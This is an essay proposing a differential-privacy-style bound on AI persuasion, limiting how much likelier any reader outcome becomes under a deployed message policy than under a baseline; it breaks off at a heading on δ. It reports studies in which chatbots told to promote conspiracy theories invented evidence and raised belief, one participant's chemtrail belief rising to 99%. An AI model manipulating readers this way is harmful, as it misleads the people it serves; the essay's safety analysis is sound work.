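# Bounding an AI message's influence relative to a baseline message, on the model of differential privacy

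## Why a limit on influence needs something to compare with

A baseline-relative bound on influence guarantees a limit on how much more likely any outcome can become when a person reads an AI system's message instead of a baseline message. It is modeled on differential privacy, a mathematical standard that requires a data release to look almost the same with or without any one person's data.

An absolute guarantee would be easier to understand. It would cap the chance of a bad outcome, or how far a person's beliefs move, without comparing the message with another. Chatbots can certainly change beliefs. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had Americans talk with chatbots about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. In one experiment, the researchers told the chatbots to argue for the theory and allowed them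 to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points on a 100-point scale, while GPT-5.2 mostly didn't follow the instruction and lowered belief.

A developer who wants to prevent this can write a rule about methods ("do not manipulate") or a rule about effects. Rules about methods are more familiar, and they require a definition of manipulation.

### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

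*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) sets out the vocabulary that researchers at Google DeepMind have since built on. Its broadest term is influence, which includes coercion (threats and irresistible incentives) and exploitation (taking unjust advantage of someone's circumstances). Persuasion influences a person's beliefs or actions in a way they can, at least in theory, resist. Rational persuasion works through relevant facts, sound reasons or trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade a person's decision-making. Deception is manipulation that instils false beliefs.

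*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), part of Google DeepMind's current work, keeps this scheme but defines manipulation a little differently, as influencing someone by deliberately circumventing or depreciating their capacity to reason. Under this definition, manipulation always does process harm, because it fails to respect a person's deliberation even when their beliefs and behaviour stay the same. It does outcome harm only if these change against the person's interest. It is hard to test whether a language model acts deliberately, because the available tests for intent require knowledge of a system's goals and its picture of the world, which are mostly implicit in a language model, as Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*.

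Other definitions use different criteria. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) stresses covertness, where the influencer hides an aim or gets around a person's scrutiny. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) counts it as manipulation to distort, withhold or structure information so as to undermine an informed decision. Carroll and colleagues found no consensus definition in 2023, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still calls the distinction between manipulation and rational persuasion contentious in practice.

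These disagreements matter because ordinary conversation mixes the categories. El-Sayed and colleagues concede that their own distinction is "hard to sustain in practice". Their example is a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise while also shaming the client's body. The shaming is manipulative by their definition because it exploits an emotional weakness. Someone who defines manipulation as covert might well not count the shaming as manipulation, since the client hears it clearly.

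Restricting a system to true statements does not remove the need for a comparison either. *JANUS* (2026) draws on older research showing that equivalent descriptions of the same facts can lead people to different judgements, and that people strategically use true statements to create false impressions, a practice called paltering. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) lists omission and misleading emphasis alongside fabrication as mechanisms of deception. Since every message omits something, calling an omission misleading requires comparing the message with some idea of the fuller one that should have replaced it.

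In a separate experiment with 818 people, Costello and colleagues measured how much influence remains under a truth rule by instructing GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. The average accuracy of its claims for the conspiracy theories rose from 67.5 to 85.6 on a 100-point scale, and the increase in people's belief fell from 11.9 points to 4.55. These changes came partly from the model sometimes arguing against the theory instead. The model still made some false claims, so true claims don't account for all of the remaining 4.55 points. But even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, belief rose by about five points.

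Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of hypothetical brain-like AI, raises a more radical doubt in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*. Byrnes looks for a principled line between counsel and manipulation, and finds none that would help in building such a system. Plain facts can change what a person wants, so a change in someone's goals cannot be the test for manipulation, though Byrnes later allowed that this might be overstated. Simply requiring the system to be indifferent to what people end up believing doesn't work either, because a good teacher optimises a pupil's beliefs by noticing where the pupil is confused and planning how to put it right. Byrnes suspects that much of the everyday distinction reflects approval, with people calling influence "counsel" when they like it and "manipulation" when they don't. Byrnes accepts that an AI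 could still learn to imitate human judgements about individual conversations. That might work quite well day to day, but it is hard to base a guarantee on judgements that the AI's own messages can gradually shift.

### What a guarantee about effects has to specify

A rule about effects avoids the dispute over methods because it refers only to what happens to the reader. Stating such a rule precisely requires four things. The first is the message policy, M, which is the probability distribution from which the system draws its message in a given situation. It is a distribution because language models choose words partly at random, so one question can have many possible answers. The second is the human model, h, a function (possibly random) from a message to what the reader then believes or does. The third is a definition of which outcomes count as bad. The fourth is a quantifier, which specifies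 whom the guarantee covers, such as the average user or every h in some class.

Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, model a recipient in nearly this way, as a function from messages to sequences of actions, some of them harmful. They prove that no algorithm can separate the harmful messages from the harmless ones if the recipient carries out any program exactly as instructed, with unlimited time and memory. Real people are not like that, and Amer, Kinczel and Long warn that their result is "not a theorem about persuasion". An absolute guarantee faces a more elementary obstacle, which comes from the quantifier and would remain even if there were no limits on what could be computed.

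Suppose a developer promises that for every h in the class, the probability of a disaster is at most some small number τ when the message comes from M. Let the class contain every function from messages to actions, and let M always send the message "The museum closes at five." The class then includes a reader who burns down the museum after reading exactly those words and does nothing unusual after reading anything else. For this reader the disaster is certain, so the promise fails. The same construction works for any message, including a kind or true one.

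Varying the wording does not help, because the class contains a reader who does something terrible on receiving any message. Picking evenly among 1,000 phrasings lowers the risk to one in a thousand only for a reader who reacts to just one of them. For the reader who reacts to any message, the probability of disaster equals the probability that the system speaks. To keep the promise, the system must therefore stay silent with probability at least 1 − τ. For τ = 0.001, it can answer at most one question in a thousand.

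Even a system that never replies fails an absolute guarantee, because an unrestricted class of people includes someone who does something terrible when no reply arrives. The silent system passes only if the class is limited to people who would have been fine without a message. That condition compares the message with silence, so the guarantee is no longer absolute and now has silence as its baseline.

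A limit on how far a message can move beliefs has the same problem, because the class includes someone whom the museum sentence takes from complete disbelief in some claim to certainty. Such a limit would also block the wrong conversations with real people. With GPT-4o under the truth rule, arguing for conspiracy theories moved average belief by 4.55 points, and arguing against them moved it by 10.98. Participants named the theories, and the researchers' fact-checking tool rated 91% of them false. A five-point limit on the average change would have allowed the chatbot that argued for these mostly false theories and prohibited the one that argued against them.

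### Who counts as a normal reader

Ordinary side information (whatever a recipient already knows from elsewhere) can lead people to behave just like the museum arsonist, however contrived that example seems. Two criminals can agree beforehand that the museum's closing time will be their signal to begin. El-Sayed and colleagues describe a case in which sound advice persuades someone to give a child a nutritious meal, and nobody knows that the child is allergic to one of the ingredients. The same recipe would be harmless to a child without the allergy, and an adviser who sees only the recipe can't tell the two cases apart.

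A developer could shrink the class to people who react normally, but would then have to define "normal". If normal people never do anything disastrous whatever they read, every system passes, including one that tries its hardest to manipulate them, and the promise is a claim about people rather than about the system. If normal people are vulnerable to some messages but not others, the developer has to know which, and so must again distinguish advice from manipulation.

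The restriction also excludes many of the people whom a guarantee should protect. Costello and colleagues describe a participant whose confidence that the government spreads chemtrails to control behaviour rose from 49% to 99% after a conversation with the standard version of GPT-4o. The average increase in that experiment was 11.9 points. A second conversation, which corrected the false claims, lowered the participant's confidence to 10%. Across all their experiments, the estimated difference between arguing for a theory and arguing against it was 17.5 points in the least movable quarter of participants and 39.1 points in the most movable quarter. People who trusted AI more were easier to move in either direction.

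A developer also can't assume that the people in a trial resemble the people who will use the system. Akbulut and colleagues found significant differences between participants in Britain, the United States and India, and caution that results from one region may not carry over to another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions users who developed strong emotional dependence or delusions after long use of companion chatbots. A class of normal readers would exclude these users almost by definition. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, specifically prohibits exploiting people's vulnerabilities where this causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm.

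### Comparing with a baseline

The alternative is to keep every reader in the class and change what the guarantee limits. The proposed guarantee requires that, for every human model, no outcome be much more likely when the message comes from the deployed policy M than when it comes from a baseline policy B. Two numbers, ε and δ, will later make "much more likely" exact.

In the museum example, if the baseline is a plain information service that would also have said "The museum closes at five", the arsonist was about as likely to start the fire either way, and the system has added little to the danger. The reader is equally strange on both sides of the comparison, so we can state the bound without describing a normal person or defining manipulation. An impossibility theorem about absolute protection also led privacy research to use a comparison. *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the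 Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (2026) describes what differential privacy offers as "relative bounds, not absolute walls".

The simplest candidate for a baseline is the state a person was in before the AI did anything. Carroll and colleagues reject it because people change anyway and many changes are good, such as becoming better informed by the news. A silent baseline brings back the arsonist problem in full, because M sends the triggering sentence and B never does. A slanted baseline has the opposite problem, since the deployed system can be equally slanted and still comply.

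The other question is whether the baseline should include true news. A traveller who learns that the airline has cancelled a flight behaves very differently from one who hears nothing. If the baseline lacks that information, a tight bound would forbid the system to pass it on, so a guarantee meant to prevent manipulation would also prevent the system from being useful. Byrnes makes this complaint about a stopgap suggested by another researcher, Max Harms, which would penalise an AI for any change in a person's values compared with what they would be if the AI did nothing.

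The proposal draws on several fields, and no paper published by early December 2026 appears to state it in full for AI messages and their effects on readers. The closest relatives bound something else:

- In copyright, *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) examines a definition called near access-freeness, which limits how likely a model is to produce any given output compared with a model that never had access to the protected work.
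- *TRAP* (2026) bounds the probability of a passage of text relative to a reference model, in order to reduce memorisation of private data, and notes that the bound is "only as good as the reference".
- *Differential Privacy in Generative AI Agents* (2026) does apply differential privacy to an AI agent's messages, but it varies the data behind the message to see what leaks out, and leaves the reader's response aside.
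- *Persuasive Privacy* (2026) borrows in the opposite direction, using the theory of persuasion to define privacy.

The argument from the museum arsonist, likewise, is a short derivation from the definitions and not a published theorem about AI.

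## How differential privacy copes with arbitrary adversaries

In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius set privacy research the absolute goal that access to a statistical database should teach nobody anything about a person that they could not learn without it. A statistical database is a collection of personal records, such as census returns or patient files, from which a curator publishes only summaries like counts and averages. Dalenius did not expect curators to reach this goal, and called eliminating disclosure "not operationally feasible" (quoted in Tschantz, Sen and Datta, 2019, *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property*).

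Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor later proved that no useful database can reach Dalenius's goal. *Differential Privacy* (Dwork, 2006) contains a first version of the proof, alongside the definition that has since replaced that goal. *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases* (Dwork and Naor, 2010) gives a fuller version of the proof.

### Why the absolute goal fails

The proof generalises a parable. Suppose that a person's exact height is a secret, and that a database publishes the average height of women of each nationality. An adversary knows that the radio host Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. This fact reveals little until the adversary looks up the Lithuanian average and can calculate Gross's exact height, even if she isn't in the database.

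Although hardly anyone has such convenient side information, Dwork and Naor show that a suitable piece exists for every useful database and practically any kind of secret. They describe usefulness by a utility vector, w, a string of bits recording the answers to questions about the data. A user can learn these answers from the published release but could not have predicted them beforehand. Some assumption of usefulness is unavoidable, because a curator who publishes a blank page protects everyone perfectly.

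The secret, y, is a string of ℓ bits. It must be hard to guess for someone who lacks the database and easy to find for someone who has it. The proof then introduces a helper who sees the whole database and prepares side information for the adversary:

1. The helper computes the useful answers w and picks a secret y.
2. The helper converts w into a string r of ℓ bits that looks like a series of fair coin flips. The raw answers will not do, because some are likelier than others. A randomness extractor, which is a function that takes w and a random seed s, smooths out the differences: r = Ext(w, s).
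3. The helper combines y and r bit by bit, writing 0 where they agree and 1 where they differ. This operation is called XOR, written ⊕. The adversary receives z = (s, y ⊕ r).
4. The adversary reads the published release, learns w, computes r from w and s, and applies XOR again to recover y.

If the secret is 1011 and r is 0110, for example, the helper hands over 1101. Combining 1101 with 0110 gives 1011 again.

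The proof must still show that z was harmless by itself, since otherwise the helper would have leaked the secret. Dwork and Naor compare the adversary with a simulator, who receives z but never sees the release. The bits of r look random to the simulator, so 1101 fits all sixteen possible secrets about equally well. Cryptographers call r a one-time pad, and here it comes from the useful answers.

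For the pad to work, w must be unpredictable enough to provide ℓ random-looking bits even to someone who knows y. The secret and the answers come from the same data, so knowing one can make the other easier to guess. Dwork and Naor therefore require somewhat more than 3ℓ bits of min-entropy in w, a measure of how improbable its most likely value is. The adversary, who has both the release and the side information, then succeeds with probability at least 1 − γ, where γ is the small chance that the database contains no suitable secret. The simulator, which has only the side information, succeeds with probability at most μ plus two tiny error terms, where μ is the small chance of exposing a secret from the release without side information.

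Adding noise to the release does not make the goal achievable. A noisy release gives the adversary a slightly different version of w, which an ordinary extractor might turn into a completely different pad. The helper can instead use a fuzzy extractor, which also produces a public string that lets anyone with a close enough version of w rebuild the same pad r. The attack also takes little computation if the helper can find a secret in the database efficiently.

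Dwork and Naor call their adversary "arguably contrived" but conclude that "the obstacle is usefulness itself". Encryption avoids this problem because the intended recipient has a key that the eavesdropper lacks. A public database has no such key, since the analyst it should inform may also be the adversary. The criminals who agree to treat a museum's closing time as their signal exploit the same weakness, because a true and useful sentence completes a plan they made elsewhere.

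### A limit on a difference

Dwork's response was to move "from absolute guarantees about disclosures to relative ones". The new guarantee concerns a randomized algorithm A, which takes a database and produces the published output. Two databases are neighbours if they differ in one person's record. The algorithm is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbours x and x′ and every set S of possible outputs,

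Pr[A(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(x′) ∈ S] + δ.

The inequality also holds with x and x′ exchanged, so it limits decreases as well as increases. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, one person's record can make an output at most about 10.5% more likely. With both at zero, the record makes no difference. Any database can be turned into any other by changing one record at a time, so the output would not depend on the data at all and would be useless. Pathiraja and Reiter (2026), in *Setting the Privacy Budget in Differential Privacy*, note that the literature recommends ε below 1, although practitioners use larger values.

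All the probabilities in the definition come from the algorithm's random choices. The definition makes no assumptions about how the data arose or what an adversary knows.

Differential privacy limits the ratio between an output's probabilities with and without one person's data, because a limit on the difference, though simpler, would allow an algorithm that always exposes someone. Kasiviswanathan and Smith (2008), in *On the 'Semantics' of Differential Privacy*, give the example of an algorithm that picks one of n people at random and publishes that person's full record. Each person faces only a 1/n chance of exposure, so the algorithm satisfies a limit of 1/n on the difference. It fails any limit on the ratio, because Alice's exact record appears with probability 1/n if she took part and probability 0 if she did not.

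The δ term partly reopens this loophole, since the same algorithm satisfies the definition with δ = 1/n, where n is the number of people. A curator therefore has to keep δ far below 1/n. Kasiviswanathan and Smith find that the guarantee stays meaningful when δ is smaller than about ε²/n.

### Randomized response

S. L. Warner proposed the simplest algorithm that satisfies the definition in 1965, before Dalenius set out his goal. It was designed for surveys with embarrassing questions, such as whether the respondent has ever shoplifted. Each respondent secretly flips a coin and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, they flip again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. They therefore give the true answer with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4.

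A shoplifter says "yes" with probability 3/4, and anyone else says "yes" with probability 1/4. These probabilities differ by a factor of 3, as do the probabilities of "no", so the method is differentially private with ε = ln 3 (about 1.1) and δ = 0.

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 10% chance that a particular respondent has shoplifted. Among 1,000 such respondents we expect 100 shoplifters, of whom 75 say "yes", and 900 others, of whom 225 say "yes". Of the 300 who say "yes", 75 are shoplifters, so a "yes" raises the observer's estimate from 10% to 25%. A "no" lowers it to 25 in 700, or about 3.6%.

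The coin flips obscure any one person's answer, but their effects largely cancel out in the total, so the researcher can still get a good estimate for the population. If a share p of people have shoplifted, the expected share of "yes" answers is 1/4 + p/2, so 30% "yes" answers imply that p is about 10%. With 10,000 respondents, the standard error of this estimate is roughly 0.9 percentage points.

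### Adversaries who know other things

The observer in this example knew only a starting probability. Dwork and Naor's adversary had a specially prepared string, and a real adversary might have newspapers, hospital gossip or another database. Kasiviswanathan and Smith represent all such knowledge as a prior belief, which can be any probability distribution over the possible databases. After seeing an output, the adversary revises this belief by Bayes' rule.

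They then consider what the adversary would have concluded from the same output if the algorithm had run with person i's record replaced by a default value. If the algorithm is ε-differentially private, the statistical distance between the two conclusions is at most e^ε − 1, or about 0.105 for ε = 0.1. Statistical distance is the largest gap between the probabilities the adversary would give the same claim in the two cases. The bound holds for every prior belief, output and person.

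Differential privacy's guarantee holds whatever side information an adversary has, because that information enters the adversary's calculation in the same way with or without any one record. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each database by the probability that this database would have produced the output. Replacing one record changes the second probability by a factor of at most e^ε and doesn't change the prior. An adversary who knows a great deal may still reach a damaging conclusion, but would have reached nearly the same one without the record.

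Their limit is uninformative once ε reaches ln 2, because e^ε − 1 is then at least 1 and no statistical distance can be greater than 1. Randomized response with ε = ln 3 is past that point. A tighter limit, separate from their theorem, follows from Bayes' rule. Since each factor lies between e^−ε and e^ε, the odds of any claim with and without the record differ by a factor of at most e^(2ε). Multiplying odds by k moves a probability by at most (√k − 1)/(√k + 1), so the two conclusions differ by at most (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1). This is about 0.05 for ε = 0.1 and exactly 0.5 for ε = ln 3.

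The guarantee also covers actions people take based on the output, through a property called post-processing. Suppose an insurer uses some rule to decide from the published output whether to offer a policy. The outputs that lead to a refusal form a set, and the definition already limits how much one record can change the probability of any set. If the rule is randomized, the limit holds for each outcome of its randomness, and so on average. The same ε and δ therefore limit how much one record can change the probability of a refusal, however complicated the rule is and whatever other files the insurer consults. In Dwork's example, the presence or absence of Terry Gross's record would not significantly affect her chance of getting coverage.

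Some closely related definitions lack this property. One variant requires the ratio to stay between e^−ε and e^ε with probability at least 1 − δ, which sounds like a more natural way to allow for rare failures. According to *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk* (Kazan, Sharma and colleagues, 2025), practitioners rarely use this variant because post-processing can break it.

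### Smoking and the causal reading

Kasiviswanathan and Smith imagine a health insurer that doesn't know of any link between smoking and lung disease. A study finds the link, which dramatically changes the insurer's opinion of the health of Alice, a smoker. The insurer then raises premiums for all smokers, including her.

Dalenius's goal compares the insurer's beliefs before and after the study, so it treats what the insurer learned as a disclosure about Alice. Differential privacy compares what the insurer would believe with and without Alice's record. The study would have found the link and Alice's premium would have risen even if she had never taken part.

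Kifer, Abowd and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy*, make the point with a real study while explaining the protections of the 2020 US census. The findings of the first Cancer Prevention Study, which ended in 1972, let anyone infer that a chain-smoking millennial has a high risk of lung cancer. This inference may raise the smoker's insurance premiums, but it cannot be a breach of confidentiality, because the study ended before the smoker was born and could not have used their data. Under a before-and-after standard, every scientific finding about people would violate the privacy of everyone it applied to.

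Tschantz and colleagues state this distinction precisely in causal terms. They read differential privacy as a limit on the effect of changing a single data point, as in an experiment where the researcher changes one thing and observes the result. They measure this effect by relative risk, as clinical trials do, dividing the probability of an outcome under one treatment by its probability under another.

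Their main example is a differentially private survey about a genetic disease, which Ada and her son Byron are thinking of joining. Byron inherited some of Ada's genes, so both records carry information about her health. Someone who observes that Ada's record is positive also learns that Byron's is more likely to be positive, so the association between Ada's record and the published result can be stronger than ε would suggest. But if an experimenter edits only Ada's record, the probability of any result changes by a factor of at most e^ε. Changing Ada's genes before Byron was born might have changed both records, so the limit would be e^(2ε). The guarantee with parameter ε therefore applies to the data Ada hands over, not to the fact about her that the data describe.

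This reading helps explain a long dispute. From 2011 onwards, several papers argued that differential privacy depends on an unstated assumption, either that people's records are independent or that the adversary already knows every record except one. Tschantz and colleagues agree that such an assumption is needed to limit what an output reveals about a person, but it is not needed to limit what the person's data point causes. Daniel Kifer and Ashwin Machanavajjhala, who raised the independence objection in 2011, both co-wrote the 2022 census paper, which adopts the causal view.

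The causal guarantee does not limit what can be inferred about a person from other people's data, which many people care about. Tschantz and colleagues mention research on training a neural network to predict sexual orientation from a photograph of someone's face. If researchers trained such a network with differential privacy, no single participant's data would have much effect on it. Anyone could still apply the network to a photograph of a participant, or of someone who had refused to take part. Refusing would accomplish almost nothing unless many others refused as well. Frank McSherry, one of the inventors of differential privacy, distinguishes secrets "from you", which the method protects, from secrets "about you", which it may not. Some researchers think that a privacy guarantee should cover both, but the Dwork–Naor theorem means that such a guarantee requires assumptions about what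 adversaries know.

### Expressing the guarantee as a risk

Few people can say whether ε = 0.8 is safe, but "your manager's suspicion could rise from 50% to 69%" is easy to understand. The two statements are equivalent in the worst case. Statements like the second compare beliefs before and after a release, so they need a way to exclude what the release reveals about the population in general. Kazan and colleagues find three in the literature: assuming that the adversary already knows everyone else's record, assuming that people's records are independent, or replacing the "before" belief with the one the adversary would hold after a release made without the person's data.

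They choose the first and suppose that the adversary's only uncertainty is whether the target is in the database. If the adversary initially gives this a probability p, then under ε-differential privacy the probability after the release is at most

p / (p + (1 − p)e^−ε).

Substituting p = 10% and ε = ln 3 gives 25%, so randomized response reaches the worst case exactly. *Bayesian Adversarial Privacy* (2026) gives the corresponding range for an adversary who starts out undecided between two databases. It runs from 1/(1 + e^ε) to 1/(1 + e^−ε), which is 25% to 75% for ε = ln 3. Kazan and colleagues also prove the converse, that an algorithm must be ε-differentially private if it keeps every such adversary within these limits for every database, target and starting probability.

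Critics have objected to limiting a ratio, because a person may not mind if a one-in-a-million risk triples but may mind very much if a high risk rises slightly. Kazan and colleagues answer that differential privacy also limits the absolute change. The adversary's probability can move by at most (e^(ε/2) − 1)/(e^(ε/2) + 1) from any starting point, which is about 27 percentage points for ε = ln 3 and 2.5 points for ε = 0.1.

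The running example is a survey in which employees say whether they feel adequately supported by their manager. The manager sees only noisy totals, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 10^−7. In the worst case, the manager knows that everyone else answered "yes" and thinks the last employee is equally likely to have answered "yes" or "no". If δ were zero, the manager's estimate of the probability that this employee answered "yes" would always stay between about 48% and 52% after seeing the totals. With the actual δ, it stays in that range with probability at least 99%.

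The difference between 99% and 1 − 10^−7 is deliberate, because saying that the limit holds except with probability δ′ requires a δ′ greater than δ and a slightly larger ε. The change in ε is negligible when δ′ is far greater than δ, as it is here. People often mistakenly interpret δ itself as the probability that the guarantee with δ = 0 fails.

Larger values of ε allow the adversary's belief to change much more. For an imaginary technology company that reports ε = 1.8 and δ = 10^−5, the adversary's belief that someone uses its services could rise from 10% to 40%, or from 50% to 86%, even if we ignore outcomes with a total probability of 5%. These are upper bounds for a very well-informed adversary, and many algorithms never reach them.

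Pathiraja and Reiter use the with-and-without comparison to choose ε. The organisation that holds the data first states how much it would let a person's participation raise an adversary's odds of learning that person's secret from a release. In their illustration, it tolerates a doubling when the adversary initially thinks that participation makes no difference to those odds, and up to a tenfold increase when the adversary initially thinks that participants are much less likely to have the sensitive trait. The organisation then adopts the smallest ε that any of these tolerances requires. *Bounds on the Posterior-to-Prior Ratios for Inclusion Belief under Bounded Differential Privacy* (2026) derives the first before-and-after limits for a common version of the definition in which neighbouring databases have the same size and δ is above zero.

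### Why the worst case is bearable

Differential privacy does not stop Dwork and Naor's adversary. An accurate enough differentially private average for Lithuanian women, combined with the fact about Terry Gross, still reveals Gross's height to within a small error. Dwork acknowledges that "a bad disclosure can still occur". The worst case is tolerable partly because the guarantee compares two worlds containing the same adversary with the same side information. It ensures only that a person's own data will not make a disclosure much more likely, and a curator can provide it without knowing who the adversary is.

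Keeping the two worlds similar usually leaves statistics about large populations useful, because one person's data hardly affect the result. Dwork measures this effect by sensitivity, the most that one record can change an answer before the curator adds noise. The sensitivity of a count is at most 1, because each person adds either 0 or 1 to it. To achieve a given ε for a count, the curator can add random noise with an average size of 1/ε, which is 10 people for ε = 0.1. If a study finds 1,500 cases of lung cancer among smokers and 100 among a similar number of non-smokers, an error of about 10 in each count would hide whether Alice is one of the 1,500 without changing the study's conclusion.

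The protection is weaker for groups, as Dwork intends. The records of c people can make an output up to e^(cε) times as likely, which is about 22,000 times for 100 people with ε = 0.1. The link between smoking and cancer shows up across thousands of records, so a study can still reveal it when the effect of each record is limited.

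## The same guarantee written for AI messages

Two substitutions turn Dwork's definition into a guarantee about AI messages. Two message policies take the place of the neighbouring databases, and a person reading a message takes the place of an analyst studying a release. A deployed system M satisfies the baseline-relative bound against a baseline B if, for every human model h and every set S of outcomes,

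Pr[h(M) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[h(B) ∈ S] + δ.

Here h(M) is what the reader believes or does after receiving a message from M. The reader's temperament, side information, plans and any randomness in their reaction are all part of h. S can contain a single outcome, such as burning down a museum, or many, such as every degree of belief in a conspiracy theory above 80%.

Both sides of the inequality use the same h, so the message must be the only difference between the two situations. If M's replies carry a label or arrive in a warmer voice, the label and voice count as part of the message. The bound must also hold separately for each user and question, because a system that treats 999 people well and manipulates the thousandth could satisfy a bound on the average.

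### Why only the messages matter

No developer can test every possible reader. Fortunately, the bound is equivalent to a condition that leaves readers out: for every set T of messages,

Pr[M ∈ T] ≤ e^ε · Pr[B ∈ T] + δ.

This condition is enough because post-processing by any randomized function preserves the guarantee, as Vadhan (2017) proves in *The Complexity of Differential Privacy*. The messages that lead a reader to an outcome in S form a set T, so the limit for T also applies to S.

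The condition is also necessary. If M sends messages from some set T more often than the condition allows, the bound fails for a reader who sells their house on receiving any message in T and keeps it otherwise, because this reader sells with exactly the probability that the message falls in T. The class of all human models includes this reader, just as it included the museum arsonist. Both halves of the proof are standard in privacy theory and hold whether the output is a statistic or a sentence.

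If δ is zero, a developer can check messages one at a time, because a bound on every message's probability ratio between M and B also bounds the ratio for any set of messages. The smallest ε that satisfies the guarantee is then the logarithm of the largest ratio of a message's probability under M to its probability under B.

This shortcut fails when δ is positive. Vadhan's counterexample for databases also works for messages. Suppose that M always sends the same manipulative text, followed by a random serial number between 1 and 1,000, and that B never sends this text. Each numbered version has probability 0.001, so each passes on its own with δ = 0.001, even though M manipulates every reader. The correct calculation adds up the amounts by which each message's probability under M exceeds e^ε times its probability under B. The total is the smallest δ that works for that ε, and is usually called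 the hockey-stick divergence, as in *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026).

Because of this equivalence, a developer who knows how likely each message is under both policies can bound the AI's influence on every reader, relative to the baseline, without studying any reader's psychology. In *Regulating algorithmic filtering on social media*, Cen and Shah (2020) similarly derive a claim about any user's decisions from the content of the feed alone.

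The bound is very strict because it must hold for every possible reader. Suppose M always outputs "The museum closes at five" and the baseline B always outputs "The museum closes at 5 p.m." The first sentence has probability 1 under M and 0 under B, and no multiple of 0 reaches 1. The bound therefore fails for every ε unless δ = 1, and with δ = 1 it excludes nothing. The two sentences mean the same thing, but they could affect a reader differently if that reader had agreed with an accomplice to act on the word "five".

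Compliance over all human models therefore requires overlap, meaning that M and B must give probability to the same messages. With δ = 0, M may send only what B might also have sent, and not much more often. Overlap is hard with long texts. If every word of a 200-word reply is 5% more likely under M than under B, the whole reply is about 17,000 times as likely. In *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025) also limit the probability of every set of outputs by a ratio, and they warn that even benign language models may overlap very little.

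### An example with three messages

Suppose a saver asks an AI system whether their bank is safe. The system has three possible replies. The plain reply explains how deposit insurance works. The framed reply gives the same facts but dwells on recent bank failures. The alarming reply urges the saver to withdraw everything today.

| Message | Probability under B | Probability under M | Ratio of M to B |
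|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Framed | 0.09 | 0.18 | 2 |
| Alarming | 0.01 | 0.02 | 2 |

The largest ratio is 2, so M satisfies the bound with ε = ln 2 (about 0.69) and δ = 0. A saver who would empty the account and lose the money only after the alarming reply has a 2% chance of ruin instead of 1%. A more anxious saver, who would also do so after the framed reply, has a 20% chance instead of 10%. No outcome becomes more than twice as likely for any saver, however suggestible. But the increase in percentage points varies greatly between people and is largest for those already at considerable risk under the baseline.

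The bound also limits how well someone who sees one reply can guess which policy produced it. If they guess "M" whenever the reply is framed or alarming, they correctly identify M in 20% of its replies and mistake B for M in 10% of B's replies. *A Statistical Viewpoint on Differential Privacy* (Su, 2024) starts from the premises that a definition of privacy should measure how well an attacker can tell two databases apart, and that post-processing should never weaken the privacy guarantee. Any such definition can depend only on the trade-off between the attacker's two kinds of error.

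Su's proof uses a theorem that the statistician David Blackwell published in 1950. Blackwell showed that if one pair of distributions is at least as easy to tell apart as another, whatever rate of false accusations we tolerate, then some random process converts the first pair into the second. For messages, the random process is a human model. So for any two distributions of outcomes that are no easier to tell apart than M and B, some possible reader produces one after reading M and the other after reading B. For instance, a reader who panics half the time on seeing a framed or alarming reply has a 10% chance of ruin under M and a 5% chance under B. So nobody can tighten the guarantee for all readers without changing one of the policies.

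### Limiting decreases as well as increases

The formula above is one-sided, because it limits only how much likelier an outcome can become. Differential privacy doesn't need to choose between one side and two, since either of two neighbouring databases can play either role. M and B have different roles, so a developer who also wants to limit decreases must add a second inequality:

Pr[h(B) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[h(M) ∈ S] + δ.

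In the bank example, the largest ratio of B to M is 0.90 to 0.80, or 1.125, so M satisfies the two-sided form with the same ε.

The two forms can differ when a system withholds something. Suppose a swimmer asks about a beach, and B mentions a dangerous current in 30% of its replies. M never mentions the current and gives B's other replies in the same proportions. Each of those replies becomes about 1.43 times as likely, which is below the limit of 2 that the one-sided form sets when ε = ln 2, so M satisfies it. A swimmer who would stay out of the water only if warned now goes in every time, instead of 70% of the time. Under the two-sided form with the same ε, M would have to mention the current in at least 15% of its replies.

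The one-sided form offers some protection against omissions, because failing to warn makes other outcomes more likely, and the bound limits those increases. If B warned 99% of swimmers, M could at most double the unwarned 1%, so it would have to warn at least 98%. But with δ = 0, M can entirely omit any message that B sends with a probability of 1 − e^−ε or less. That threshold is 50% for ε = ln 2 and 9.5% for ε = 0.1.

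The two-sided form also has a drawback. When δ is zero, M must be able to send everything B can send, including B's mistakes. Suppose a developer builds M by drawing replies from B, discarding the worst 5% and drawing again. This M satisfies the one-sided form with an ε of about 0.05, since every surviving reply becomes 1/0.95 times as likely. Unless the developer raises δ to 0.05, M fails the two-sided form at every ε, because it can never send the discarded replies. A developer who mainly fears that M will add something manipulative may therefore prefer the one-sided form, perhaps with a separate requirement to give particular warnings.

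### What δ allows

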